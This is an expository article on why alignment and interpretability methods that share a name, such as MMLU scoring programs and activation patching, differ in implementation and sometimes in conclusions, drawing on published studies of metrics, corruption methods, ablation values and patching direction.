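# Shared method names and differing implementations in alignment research

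## What it means for two studies to use the same method

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of the experimental work is identified by the name of a technique, such as activation patching, steering vectors, red-teaming or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two teams can both report using activation patching even if they chose different metrics, comparison inputs, data and software. These differences sometimes reverse a finding and sometimes have no effect. Whether the field is converging on shared methods therefore depends on what counts as sharing a method.

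### One model, one benchmark, three programs

Different implementations of the same benchmark can give a model very different scores, even though a benchmark is simpler than any alignment technique. A well-documented case from 2023 involves MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Users of Hugging Face's public model ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, noticed that Meta's language model LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff looked for the cause by running the same models through three programs that compute an MMLU score: the original code from the Berkeley team that built the test, Stanford's HELM suite, and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the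 leaderboard used. The largest LLaMA model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7% under HELM and 48.8% under the Harness, with identical weights.

| Model | HELM | Berkeley code | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 47.0 | 37.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

Strong models scored lower under the Harness and weak ones scored higher, so adjusting every Harness score by the same amount would not correct the results. The ranking also changed. LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM and 7.8 under the Berkeley code, but trails it by 3.9 under the Harness.

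The three prompts looked almost alike. Those from the Berkeley code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject of the questions. The Harness prompt omitted that line and had the word "Choices" before the options. The HELM and Harness prompts had "Question:" before each question, and the Berkeley prompt did not. All three included the same five worked examples before the test question, though possibly in a different order.

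The programs differ more in how they extract an answer. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The Berkeley code takes the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and picks the highest. HELM lets the model produce a token from its whole vocabulary and checks whether that token is the right letter. The Harness scored each complete answer, letter and text together, by adding up log probabilities:

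score(answer) = log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the answer's tokens, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Every extra token adds a negative term to the sum, so longer answers tend to score lower unless the program divides the sum by n, which was optional.

Hugging Face varied the prompt and the answer extraction method together, so its figures don't show how much each contributed to the 14.9-point gap. The HELM and Berkeley code also differ in both respects, yet their scores for LLaMA-65B are within 0.1 points of each other. This makes the scoring of full answer texts the more likely cause of the gap, but confirming it would require changing the prompt and the extraction method separately.

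The Harness community soon rewrote its MMLU code to match the original, so it no longer produces the 48.8, but the underlying problem persisted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized model makers for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompting techniques, including Google in its announcement of Gemini. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models and catalogued 37 cases in which two codebases give different success rates, costs or timings for the same evidence. When they re-graded saved outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the reporting rule, scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks on τ-bench, a test of tool use. These are the large cases from a search for discrepancies, so they can't be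 used to estimate how often two codebases agree.

### The four methods

MMLU has a fixed list of questions and a known right answer to each. Most alignment methods have neither, so their users have more to decide.

Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a neural network matter for a behaviour. An activation is a numerical state that the network computes while processing an input. Researchers run a model on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copy an activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. A related method, ablation, replaces the activation with a value such as zero or an average to remove the information it carries. Researchers combine many such tests to propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour.

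A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to push the text toward a chosen quality, such as politeness. One common way to make a politeness vector is to take the model's average activation over polite texts and subtract its average over rude ones.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, usually with prompts meant to elicit something it should refuse. The attacker can be a person or another program. Researchers tend to report an attack success rate. This is the share of harmful goals for which the attack counts as a success, according to a judge (a person, a rule or a model) and a stated counting rule.

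Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences to train a model. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its outputs receive a higher predicted reward. Most implementations also penalise the first model for moving far from its original behaviour.

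### Names, specifications and material choices

A method name is the label researchers give their procedure, such as "activation patching" or "MMLU". The specification is the full list of choices that determine what the method does in one study, and each choice is an axis. For MMLU, the axes include the prompt template, the number and order of the worked examples, and the rule that turns probabilities into an answer. For activation patching, they include the metric, the layer and the pair of inputs. A paper usually states some of these choices, and the code sets the rest, often through defaults that nobody on the team consciously picked.

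A choice is material if changing it alone changes the study's conclusion, so the same choice can be material to one conclusion and not to another. Switching from HELM to the old Harness reverses the finding that LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B, but LLaMA-65B beats LLaMA-13B under all three programs. The top five of Hugging Face's eight models rank in the same order under HELM and the Berkeley code. Falcon-7B moves from sixth place to last between the two, but its scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the change may well be noise.

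The definition also requires varying one axis at a time, which most comparisons don't do. Hugging Face showed that the prompt and extraction rule are material together, but did not show that either is material alone.

Two specifications can also differ in their estimand, the quantity a reported number is meant to estimate. Suppose a model's most probable next token is "Zygote", but the correct letter is the most probable of the four answer letters. The Berkeley code counts this as correct and HELM does not. The Berkeley code estimates how often the model prefers the right option when it has to choose among four, while HELM estimates how often the model actually gives the right option. Both are reasonable quantities to estimate, and neither is a faulty measurement of the other.

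### Three things "same method" can mean

A claim that two studies used the same method can mean that the methods have the same name, that their specifications match, or that their procedures lead to the same conclusion. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

The Harness and the Berkeley code, both used to compare LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, implement the MMLU benchmark differently. Method names in alignment research can also cover different implementations. Seven circuit studies used patching with differing specifications, and several variants of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO go by the same name.

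Specifications can match where names and conclusions do not. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, reviewed recent work that measures social concepts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They found nearly identical similarity measures in use for distinct and sometimes contradictory concepts. Their algebra explains how this can happen. Let an embedding e consist of a part c that reflects the concept of interest and a part z that reflects everything else, such as topic and style. The squared distance between two documents i and j is then

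‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

and the total does not reveal which term made it large. Imagine two teams that compute this distance between a new paper and its predecessors, with the same encoder and the same texts. One team calls the result novelty and concludes that the paper breaks new ground. The other calls it topical drift and concludes that the paper merely changed the subject. Their numbers agree to the last decimal.

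Two studies can also share a conclusion without sharing a method name or specification. Suppose one team patches activations and another adds steering vectors, and both conclude that a certain middle layer represents whether a statement is true. Few of the choices that specify one procedure apply to the other. Their agreement is probably more persuasive than agreement between two patching studies with the same settings, since a flaw in one procedure is less likely to recur in the other.

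### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have had names for two of these confusions for about a century. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names differ. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first to Edward Thorndike's *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904) and the second to Truman Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). Kelley's example of a jangle was "intelligence" and "achievement", which he treated as two terms for the same phenomenon. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives a current example, "grit" and "conscientiousness", since questionnaires for both can use statements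 like "I finish whatever I begin".

*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* (Lee, Godwin and Drieghe, 2024) compared two standard tests that are both called reading comprehension tests. In two earlier studies by the same group, scores on the tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15. The new experiment recorded the eye movements of 91 adults at a university as they read for easier and harder questions. Scores on one test predicted how readers adapted their pace over time, but scores on the other did not show a similar pattern. The second test also had low reliability, which weakens its correlation with any other measure, so the mismatch may partly reflect measurement error rather than a difference in what the tests measure. In either case, a researcher choosing between the tests can't assume they are interchangeable.

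Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, extended the idea from psychological traits to statistical procedures, which are much closer to the alignment case. Psychologists use exploratory factor analysis to look for a few hidden factors behind many test items. They often run one version of it, principal axis factoring with promax rotation, in either SPSS or the psych package for R. Grieder and Steiner found five differences between the two implementations. For instance, both programs repeat a calculation until its results change by less than 0.001, but SPSS applies that threshold to the largest change in any single item's estimate, while psych applies it to the change in the sum over all items, a difference that a methods section is very unlikely to mention.

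Across 247 real data sets, the differences between the two programs' solutions ranged from negligible to very large, and in 42% of the sets at least one item was assigned to a different factor. Grieder and Steiner also simulated 216,000 data sets for which they knew the true structure. Some combinations of settings did better on average, but none was best for every data set, so neither program can simply be declared correct and the other broken.

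Hanfstingl and colleagues propose a test for each fallacy, as a call for research and not yet as a working tool. Different results from studies with the same specification may indicate a jingle. Results more alike than chance would allow, from studies with different specifications, may indicate a jangle. The first test transfers well to alignment methods. When two labs follow the same written recipe and get different results, the likely explanations are chance or an axis that the recipe leaves out. The second test is less reliable, because different specifications that give similar results may be one procedure under several names or distinct procedures that confirm one another. Telling these apart requires reading the specifications.

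### Three kinds of convergence

Nominal convergence is a rise in the share of papers that use the same method name. Specification agreement is the degree to which studies that name the same method made the same choices in implementing it. Conclusion agreement is the degree to which different specifications lead to the same finding.

Assuming that papers increasingly implement a method the same way because more of them use its name is the jingle fallacy. Suppose that in one year 10 of 100 papers use activation patching, all with the same specification, and that some years later 40 of 100 do, spread evenly over 20 specifications. The name has become more common, but the chance that two randomly chosen patching papers made the same choices has fallen from certainty to 1 in 39. Conversely, if several groups settle on one procedure but each gives it a different name, a count of names will wrongly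 suggest that their practices are diverging.

Specifications seldom match in full, so anyone who measures their agreement must decide how close a match to require. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* reports that, in personality questionnaires, the number of jingle and jangle fallacies depended on the cutoff for treating two scales as different, while the ratio between the two stayed similar across cutoffs. If specifications behave the same way, comparisons between methods or between years may be more reliable than any absolute level of agreement.

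Nominal convergence does not guarantee conclusion agreement either, because variants that share a name may differ on a material choice. Conclusion agreement also requires that studies reach the same finding using different specifications. Any team that ran the January 2023 Harness on LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B would have ranked Falcon-40B higher, and ten such teams would have agreed because they ran the same code. If five of them had used HELM instead, the two groups would have disagreed, showing that the ranking depends on the evaluation program, though all ten papers would still have named the benchmark as "MMLU".

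## How procedural choices change the results of activation patching

Hugging Face changed the MMLU prompt and scoring rule together, so it was unclear which change mattered. Researchers have rerun published activation patching experiments while changing one setting at a time, which makes it possible to see which settings matter.

### Three runs of one model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, split the Eiffel Tower example into three runs:

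1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the software saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the software overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

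If "Paris" is much more likely in the third run than in the second, the component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Researchers repeat the third run for each component. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, or MLP layers, which process each token position separately.

"Much more likely" needs a metric. Let cl, \* and pt stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs, r for "Paris" and r′ for "Rome". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, and LD is the logit of r minus the logit of r′. Zhang and Nanda compare three definitions of the patching effect:

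- Probability: P_pt(r) − P_\*(r)
- Normalised logit difference: (LD_pt − LD_\*) / (LD_cl − LD_\*)
- KL divergence: D(P_cl ‖ P_\*) − D(P_cl ‖ P_pt)

D measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the third definition uses every token in the vocabulary, not just the two cities. A normalised logit difference of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

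The same patch can score very differently on these metrics. For example, a model that can answer only "Paris" or "Rome" might have a logit difference of 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The patch closes 25% of the gap in logit difference and about 48% of the gap in KL divergence. It closes only about 10% of the gap in probability, because the probability of "Paris" rises from 1.8% to 11.9%, compared with 98.2% in the clean run.

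### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum is an example of symmetric token replacement. The main alternative, Gaussian noising, keeps the Eiffel Tower prompt and adds random noise to the input embeddings of the landmark's name.

In a 2022 study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise and found that the effects were concentrated in the early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, they also found a clear peak around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak was barely noticeable. Across the variants they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise. The choice of corruption method therefore matters to the claim that factual recall concentrates in those layers.

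Token replacement sometimes gives more concentrated results than noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, its results were up to four times as concentrated, while on multiplication the two methods nearly matched. As with the MMLU programs, no fixed correction converts one method's results into the other's.

Zhang and Nanda also tested a task whose mechanism was better understood. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice. Name mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads use the information about the repetition to steer them away from the repeated name. Negative name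 mover heads make the right answer less likely.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise, and patched each attention head in turn over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In a label such as 9.9, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

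| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
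| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Four heads get the same result in all six settings: 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 help, and 10.7 hurts. The disagreements come partly from the cutoff, since a small change in a head's score can move it from one side to the other. The disagreement over head 0.10 is more serious. Earlier evidence indicates that it helps with the task, but it appears harmful when noise is combined with probability or KL divergence.

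Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off distribution, into internal states that did not occur in training, where its components no longer work as usual. They checked this on the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under token replacement, the pattern is the same but with the two names' roles switched. Under noise, the heads split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads recovers the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

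The choice of which token to corrupt changed the list of important heads at least as much. Every setting in the table corrupts the second "John" and misses two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, five of the six settings detected all three name movers, but none detected any S-inhibition heads.

### Metrics and windows

Measuring patching effects by probability can hide components that hurt performance, because probability cannot fall below zero. With token replacement, the average probability of the original correct answer in the corrupted run is already 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which did not reach the detection cutoff of −0.027, although both other metrics detected it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to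 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative name mover, while logit difference still could.

The metric also affects where in a prompt the important computation seems to happen. In the factual recall experiments with noise, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 1.74 under probability and 0.77 under logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect only under probability. With token replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token had the larger effect under both metrics.

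In a third task, GPT-2 small completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. When the prompt is corrupted with noise, head 6.1 appears to hurt performance when measured by logit difference but to help when measured by probability or KL divergence. Two other heads (7.10 and 9.1) appear helpful in all six combinations of corruption and metric. Results are similar for completing Python documentation, where heads 3.0 and 3.6 are in every list but the other heads vary a lot. These choices seem to have little effect on whether the strongest components are found, but they do affect claims about a complete set of components.

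The last setting that Zhang and Nanda varied was the number of layers patched at once. Meng and colleagues had restored several neighbouring MLP layers together, which is called sliding window patching. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer alone and adding up the effects. In the original set-up, with noise and probability, the joint patch gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Single layers showed only a weak peak. A joint patch may block corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or the layers may have a combined effect that none has alone. In both cases, the result applies to the whole window and doesn't support a claim about the layer at its centre.

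Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by token replacement wherever suitable replacement tokens exist, and measuring effects by logit difference rather than probability. They advise patching single layers first and trying several choices of which tokens to corrupt. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched in only one direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one.

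### Seven studies and six axes

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how researchers test a circuit once they have proposed one. The usual test measures faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's performance. Miller and colleagues treat activation patching as a kind of ablation, and they describe a test by six choices:

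- granularity: whether the parts of the model are layers, attention heads, neurons or something smaller
- component: whether the researcher replaces a part's whole output (a node), the signal from one part to another (an edge), or the signal along a path through the model
- value: whether the replacement is zero, an average, noise, or an activation from another input (resample ablation)
- token positions: whether the replacement applies at every token or only at certain ones
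- direction: whether the researcher removes information from a clean run or restores it in a corrupted run
- set: whether the researcher intervenes on the circuit or on everything outside it

They then recorded these choices for seven earlier works.

| Work | Granularity | Component | Value | Tokens | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues (2020), gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean activation | All | Restore | Circuit |
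| Meng and colleagues (2022), factual recall | Layers | Node | Clean activation | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), IOI | Heads | Node to test, path to discover | Mean | Specific | Remove | Outside circuit |
| Conmy and colleagues (2023), automated discovery | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted activation | All | Remove | Outside circuit |
| Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), Python documentation | Heads | Node | Clean activation | All to test, specific to discover | Restore | Circuit |
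| Hanna and colleagues (2023), later years | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted activation | All | Remove | Outside circuit |
| Nanda and colleagues (2023), sports players | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted activation | Specific | Remove | Outside circuit |

No two rows of the table match, though the last two differ only in token positions. Counting the matching cells would give an agreement score. Two of the works used one specification to discover a circuit and another to test it.

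The six axes leave out the corruption method and the metric, both of which Zhang and Nanda found to affect results. The first two rows have the same entry under "value" because both studies restored clean activations, but Vig and colleagues corrupted their prompts by swapping words, while Meng and colleagues used noise. Miller and colleagues also treat the metric as a separate choice. Two studies could therefore match on all six axes and still get different results because they used different corruption methods or metrics.

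### What happened to the 87%

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by running GPT-2 small on clean prompts and replacing the activations outside the circuit with averages. They took these averages over prompts with three unrelated names, using about seven examples for each sentence template. They then calculated how much of the full model's logit difference survived:

faithfulness = 100 × (average LD of the circuit alone) / (average LD of the full model)

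On its own, the circuit favoured the right name 87% as strongly as the whole model did. A score above 100% would mean that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model, and a score below 0% would mean that it favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit using a different procedure.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
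| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at all token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The score also depends on the order of the names in the sentence. With edge ablation at specific token positions, the median is well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think this version best matches the hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular tokens. The published 87% looked more reassuring but came from a test that matched the hypothesis less closely.

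The choice in the last row of the table affects only how scores are averaged, not the model runs. Suppose that on one prompt the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3, which is 75% of the full model's. On a second prompt, the full model has 0.5 and the circuit has 1, or 200%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. The first calculation weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, while the second weights all prompts equally. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name therefore have little effect on the first figure but a large effect on the second. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

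Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average near 100% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit scores far above or below that.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits, one of which is for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced every activation in the model with an average, the model got about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations carried evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with this replacement. This doesn't refute the original study, which was meant to locate where recall happens, not to identify a full circuit.

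### A toy model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it is hard to say which test is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers that the tool Tracr compiles from a written program. One reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

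This model has a connection from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The connection carries several kinds of information, but the head uses only one of them, the position of each letter in the string. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on how one ablates it:

- Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros. This destroys the position information, the model fails, and the connection counts as part of the circuit.
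- Resample ablation replaces the signal with the one from another string. The third letter is still in third place, so the position information survives, the model works as before, and the connection is not part of the circuit.

Arthur Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three algorithms that search for circuits. The algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, but they were scored against the edges that zero ablation requires, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the edges that resample ablation requires. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the original shortfall was largely due to the mismatch between ablation methods.

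### Poor measurements and different questions

In the experiments so far, settings disagree for two reasons. Sometimes both are meant to measure the same quantity and one measures it badly. Sometimes they correctly measure different quantities, or estimands. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine having unlimited data and fully knowing how the model works. If the results would still disagree and neither would be wrong, the estimands are different.

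Some procedural choices measure the intended quantity poorly. Mean ablation requires the mean activation over a distribution, and a few examples per template estimate it imprecisely. Probability cannot fall below zero, so it is a poor metric for a researcher who wants to find harmful components. Gaussian noise is probably also a poor choice for learning how the model normally distinguishes two landmarks, although the evidence that it disrupts the model's normal workings is tentative.

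In the toy model, the circuit has to establish each letter's position under zero ablation, but resample ablation provides the positions. The choice of which names to corrupt in the IOI sentence also changes what patching tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that recognise a question about political leaders in general, because both prompts activate them equally.

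The direction of patching is the least obvious choice that affects the results. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough (an OR gate), restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

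Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, made the difference exact. Let Y be the model's performance:

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean run, component corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run, component clean) − Y(corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Suppose performance is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the behaviour requires both components A and B, A has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0, so the interaction is 1. If either component is enough, A has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so the interaction is −1.

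Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by each effect and compared the rankings. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the direction hardly mattered. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated ones. On the task with later years, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Whether the direction matters thus depends on the corrupted prompt, which is chosen separately. Testing every combination of settings can reveal such dependencies, which changing one setting at a time from a single starting point can miss.

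This problem may not show up in toy models. In 99 of 129 compiled Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component and input pair. A benchmark built on such programs could make noising and denoising look interchangeable when they are not.

A reader cannot tell from the name "activation patching" which procedure a study used. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models (Nadaf, 2026), a single activation patching tool offers noising, denoising and zero ablation as modes. Conversely, Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for activation patching, so readers may wrongly assume that these are different methods (the jangle fallacy). They advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for noise corruption and others use it for any patching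 from clean to corrupted.

### Whether best-practice advice settles the matter

One could argue that these differences are temporary, that early studies differed because nobody had compared the options, and that the field now has published advice to follow.

Researchers can agree on a standard method when the alternative measures poorly. If probability can't detect a harmful component, researchers who look for such components should use another metric, and nothing of value is lost if everybody switches. But researchers who ask different questions may need different methods, which is why Miller and colleagues decline to prescribe a single ablation. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that behavior as given and want to know how the model selects the right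 name. Their narrower, firm recommendations are that circuits specified as edges be tested on edges, that circuits specified at certain tokens be tested at those tokens, and that papers describe the procedure precisely.

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice also depends on the purpose of the experiment. They recommend small differences between prompts for exploring a model and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit. They prefer noising in some situations and denoising in others. Two teams could therefore both follow this advice and specify activation patching differently. A fixed standard would make their numbers easier to compare, but it would prevent one team from investigating its question.

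### Patching and ablation in an idealised model

One might still hope that patching and ablation disagree only because real networks are messy. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they can disagree even in a model with no interactions between components. The model adds up contributions and decides by the sign of the total:

s(x) = c + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

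Here αᵢ(x) is the level of component i on input x, βᵢ is its weight in the decision, and c is a constant (Khemais allows a more general term). Take an input A with a positive score and an input B with a negative one. Patching component i from A into B changes the score on B by

βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

while ablating the component changes it by

−βᵢαᵢ(B)

The first quantity depends on the contrast between the two inputs, and the second depends only on the component's level on B. Neither limits the size of the other.

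Khemais constructs an example in which patching and ablation lead to opposite conclusions. It has two components, each with a β of 1 and a level of 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and c is 0. The score is therefore 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component raises the score on B to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which does not change the decision. A researcher who patches will correctly report that each component is sufficient to reverse the decision, while one who ablates will correctly report that neither is necessary for it.

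Khemais attributes this to redundancy between the components. But the same arithmetic works with a single component if c is −0.5, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation.

In the paper, ablation means editing a network's weights, whereas patching changes activations in one run. Their results differ because patching inserts a value from another input, while ablation removes a direction without inserting anything. The difference does not come from editing weights rather than activations, since Khemais proves that, for a single component, removing a direction from the weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activation.

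A small transformer trained on an artificial recall task behaved similarly. Patching one MLP layer moved the output slightly past its target, with a median recovery of 1.043, and flipped the top answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights behind the same layer still left 57% of answers correct. The theorem shows that such conflicts are possible, and this network shows that they can arise through training, but neither shows how often they occur in large language models.

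### Practice since the advice appeared

Practice has become more uniform in some ways. Heimersheim and Nanda observed in 2024 that researchers now rarely used Gaussian noise, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance. There are exceptions to both. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses noise-based settings to study a model for tabular data, and restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Its use of noise may fall under Zhang and Nanda's exception for inputs without natural replacement tokens. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also restores clean activations, averaged over several runs, and scores the result by probability, the metric that Zhang and Nanda advise against.

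Researchers have not settled on a replacement value. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) use mean ablation. The latter acknowledges that a stricter test exists and that its circuits had much more trouble passing even part of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resample ablation, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main results. All three methods remain in use, though these few papers can't establish how common each is.

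The clearer change is that authors now check whether the choice matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) audits the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions, and cites Miller and colleagues on the issue. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) adopts their view that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task, and uses two kinds of corrupted prompt.

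In some of these checks, the procedural choice did not change the result. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible cut its accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value chosen for each input. The effect was so large that the choice of replacement value could make little difference.

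*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job. The usual method, ablating one head at a time, identified backup heads with a score (area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. The paper's new method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacement values tested. A better procedure can therefore make results much less sensitive to the replacement value.

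Papers still use the word "faithfulness" for several formulas. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines it as a KL divergence, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) subtracts the corrupted score from both before dividing, and counts a circuit as faithful if the result is at least 85%. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the corrupted run −4. Wang and colleagues' ratio is 3/4, or 75%. Subtracting the corrupted score first gives 7/8, or 87.5%, which is above the 85% threshold.

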